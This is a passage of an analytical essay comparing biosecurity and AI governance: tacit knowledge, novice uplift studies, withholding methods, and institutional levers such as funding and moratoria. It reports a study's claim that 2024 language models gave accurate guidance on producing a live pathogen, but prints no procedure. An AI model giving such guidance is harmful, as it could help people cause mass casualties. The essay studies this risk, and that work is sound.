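Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments give far too much weight to tacit knowledge. Their main historical example is a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemistry and built a bomb. They also report that all three of the 2024 language models they questioned gave accurate guidance on producing a live disease-causing virus. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

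The dialogues show that the models had much of the explicit knowledge, but not that a beginner could have followed it. Nobody tested this in a laboratory, and people who know the subject ask better questions than novices do. The Norwegian case concerns chemistry, which is more predictable than living organisms. It is also a single success, so it can't show how many others tried and gave up.

But Brent and McKelvey are right that averages can mislead. Hong and colleagues measured what typical volunteers achieve in eight weeks, and five of the 76 people who worked without a language model still completed the central tasks. Those tasks are far from making a weapon, but a barrier that stops 93% of people is not very reassuring if many try, or if one determined person keeps trying for years. An exceptional individual matters much less to a bomb programme, which needs a whole industry.

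### Few people and little equipment

In biology, a handful of people with an ordinary laboratory might do great harm, even if most such groups would fail as Aum did, so a leaked method might be useful to anyone with the skill to apply it. Training a leading language model takes thousands of chips, which no small group could hide or afford, so a leaked method for large training runs is useful only to some companies and states. The case for withholding is therefore stronger in biology, and a biologist's reasons for censoring a paper do not automatically justify an AI company's secrecy about how it runs its chips.

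Fine-tuning is closer to the biology case, because a small group with a downloaded model may lack only the data recipe. Withholding the recipe could keep many people from gaining the capability, as the botulinum researchers hoped to do by withholding their sequence. This would work only until someone else built a similar dataset.

The need for practical skill is probably a weaker safeguard in AI than in biology. A cell culture may die for reasons a researcher cannot see, and she may not notice for days, whereas AI engineers can copy code exactly and test most changes quickly. The novices had to learn manual techniques, while AI agents can already carry out some machine-learning experiments themselves. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes biological workflows as increasingly automated too, so this difference may shrink.

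The organisational problems seen in biotechnology carry over better to AI. The Soviet programme and Meta's Llama 4 team both had money, literature and trained staff, and both had trouble making the parts work together. The isolation that Ouagrham-Gormley describes would also slow a state that trained a model in secret, but the Soviet Union showed that a state willing to waste enough money can succeed anyway.

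Biotechnology and AI differ most in their institutions. Biologists depend on grants and journals, which gave American officials some influence over what they did and published. AI companies fund their own research and can publish it on their own websites, so a funding ban like the one in 2026 would barely affect them. A pause like the 1974 moratorium would need the agreement of only a few frontier companies, fewer than the number of laboratories that observed the moratorium. But those companies compete for billions of dollars, and Berg named economic self-interest as one reason he did not expect Asilomar to work again.
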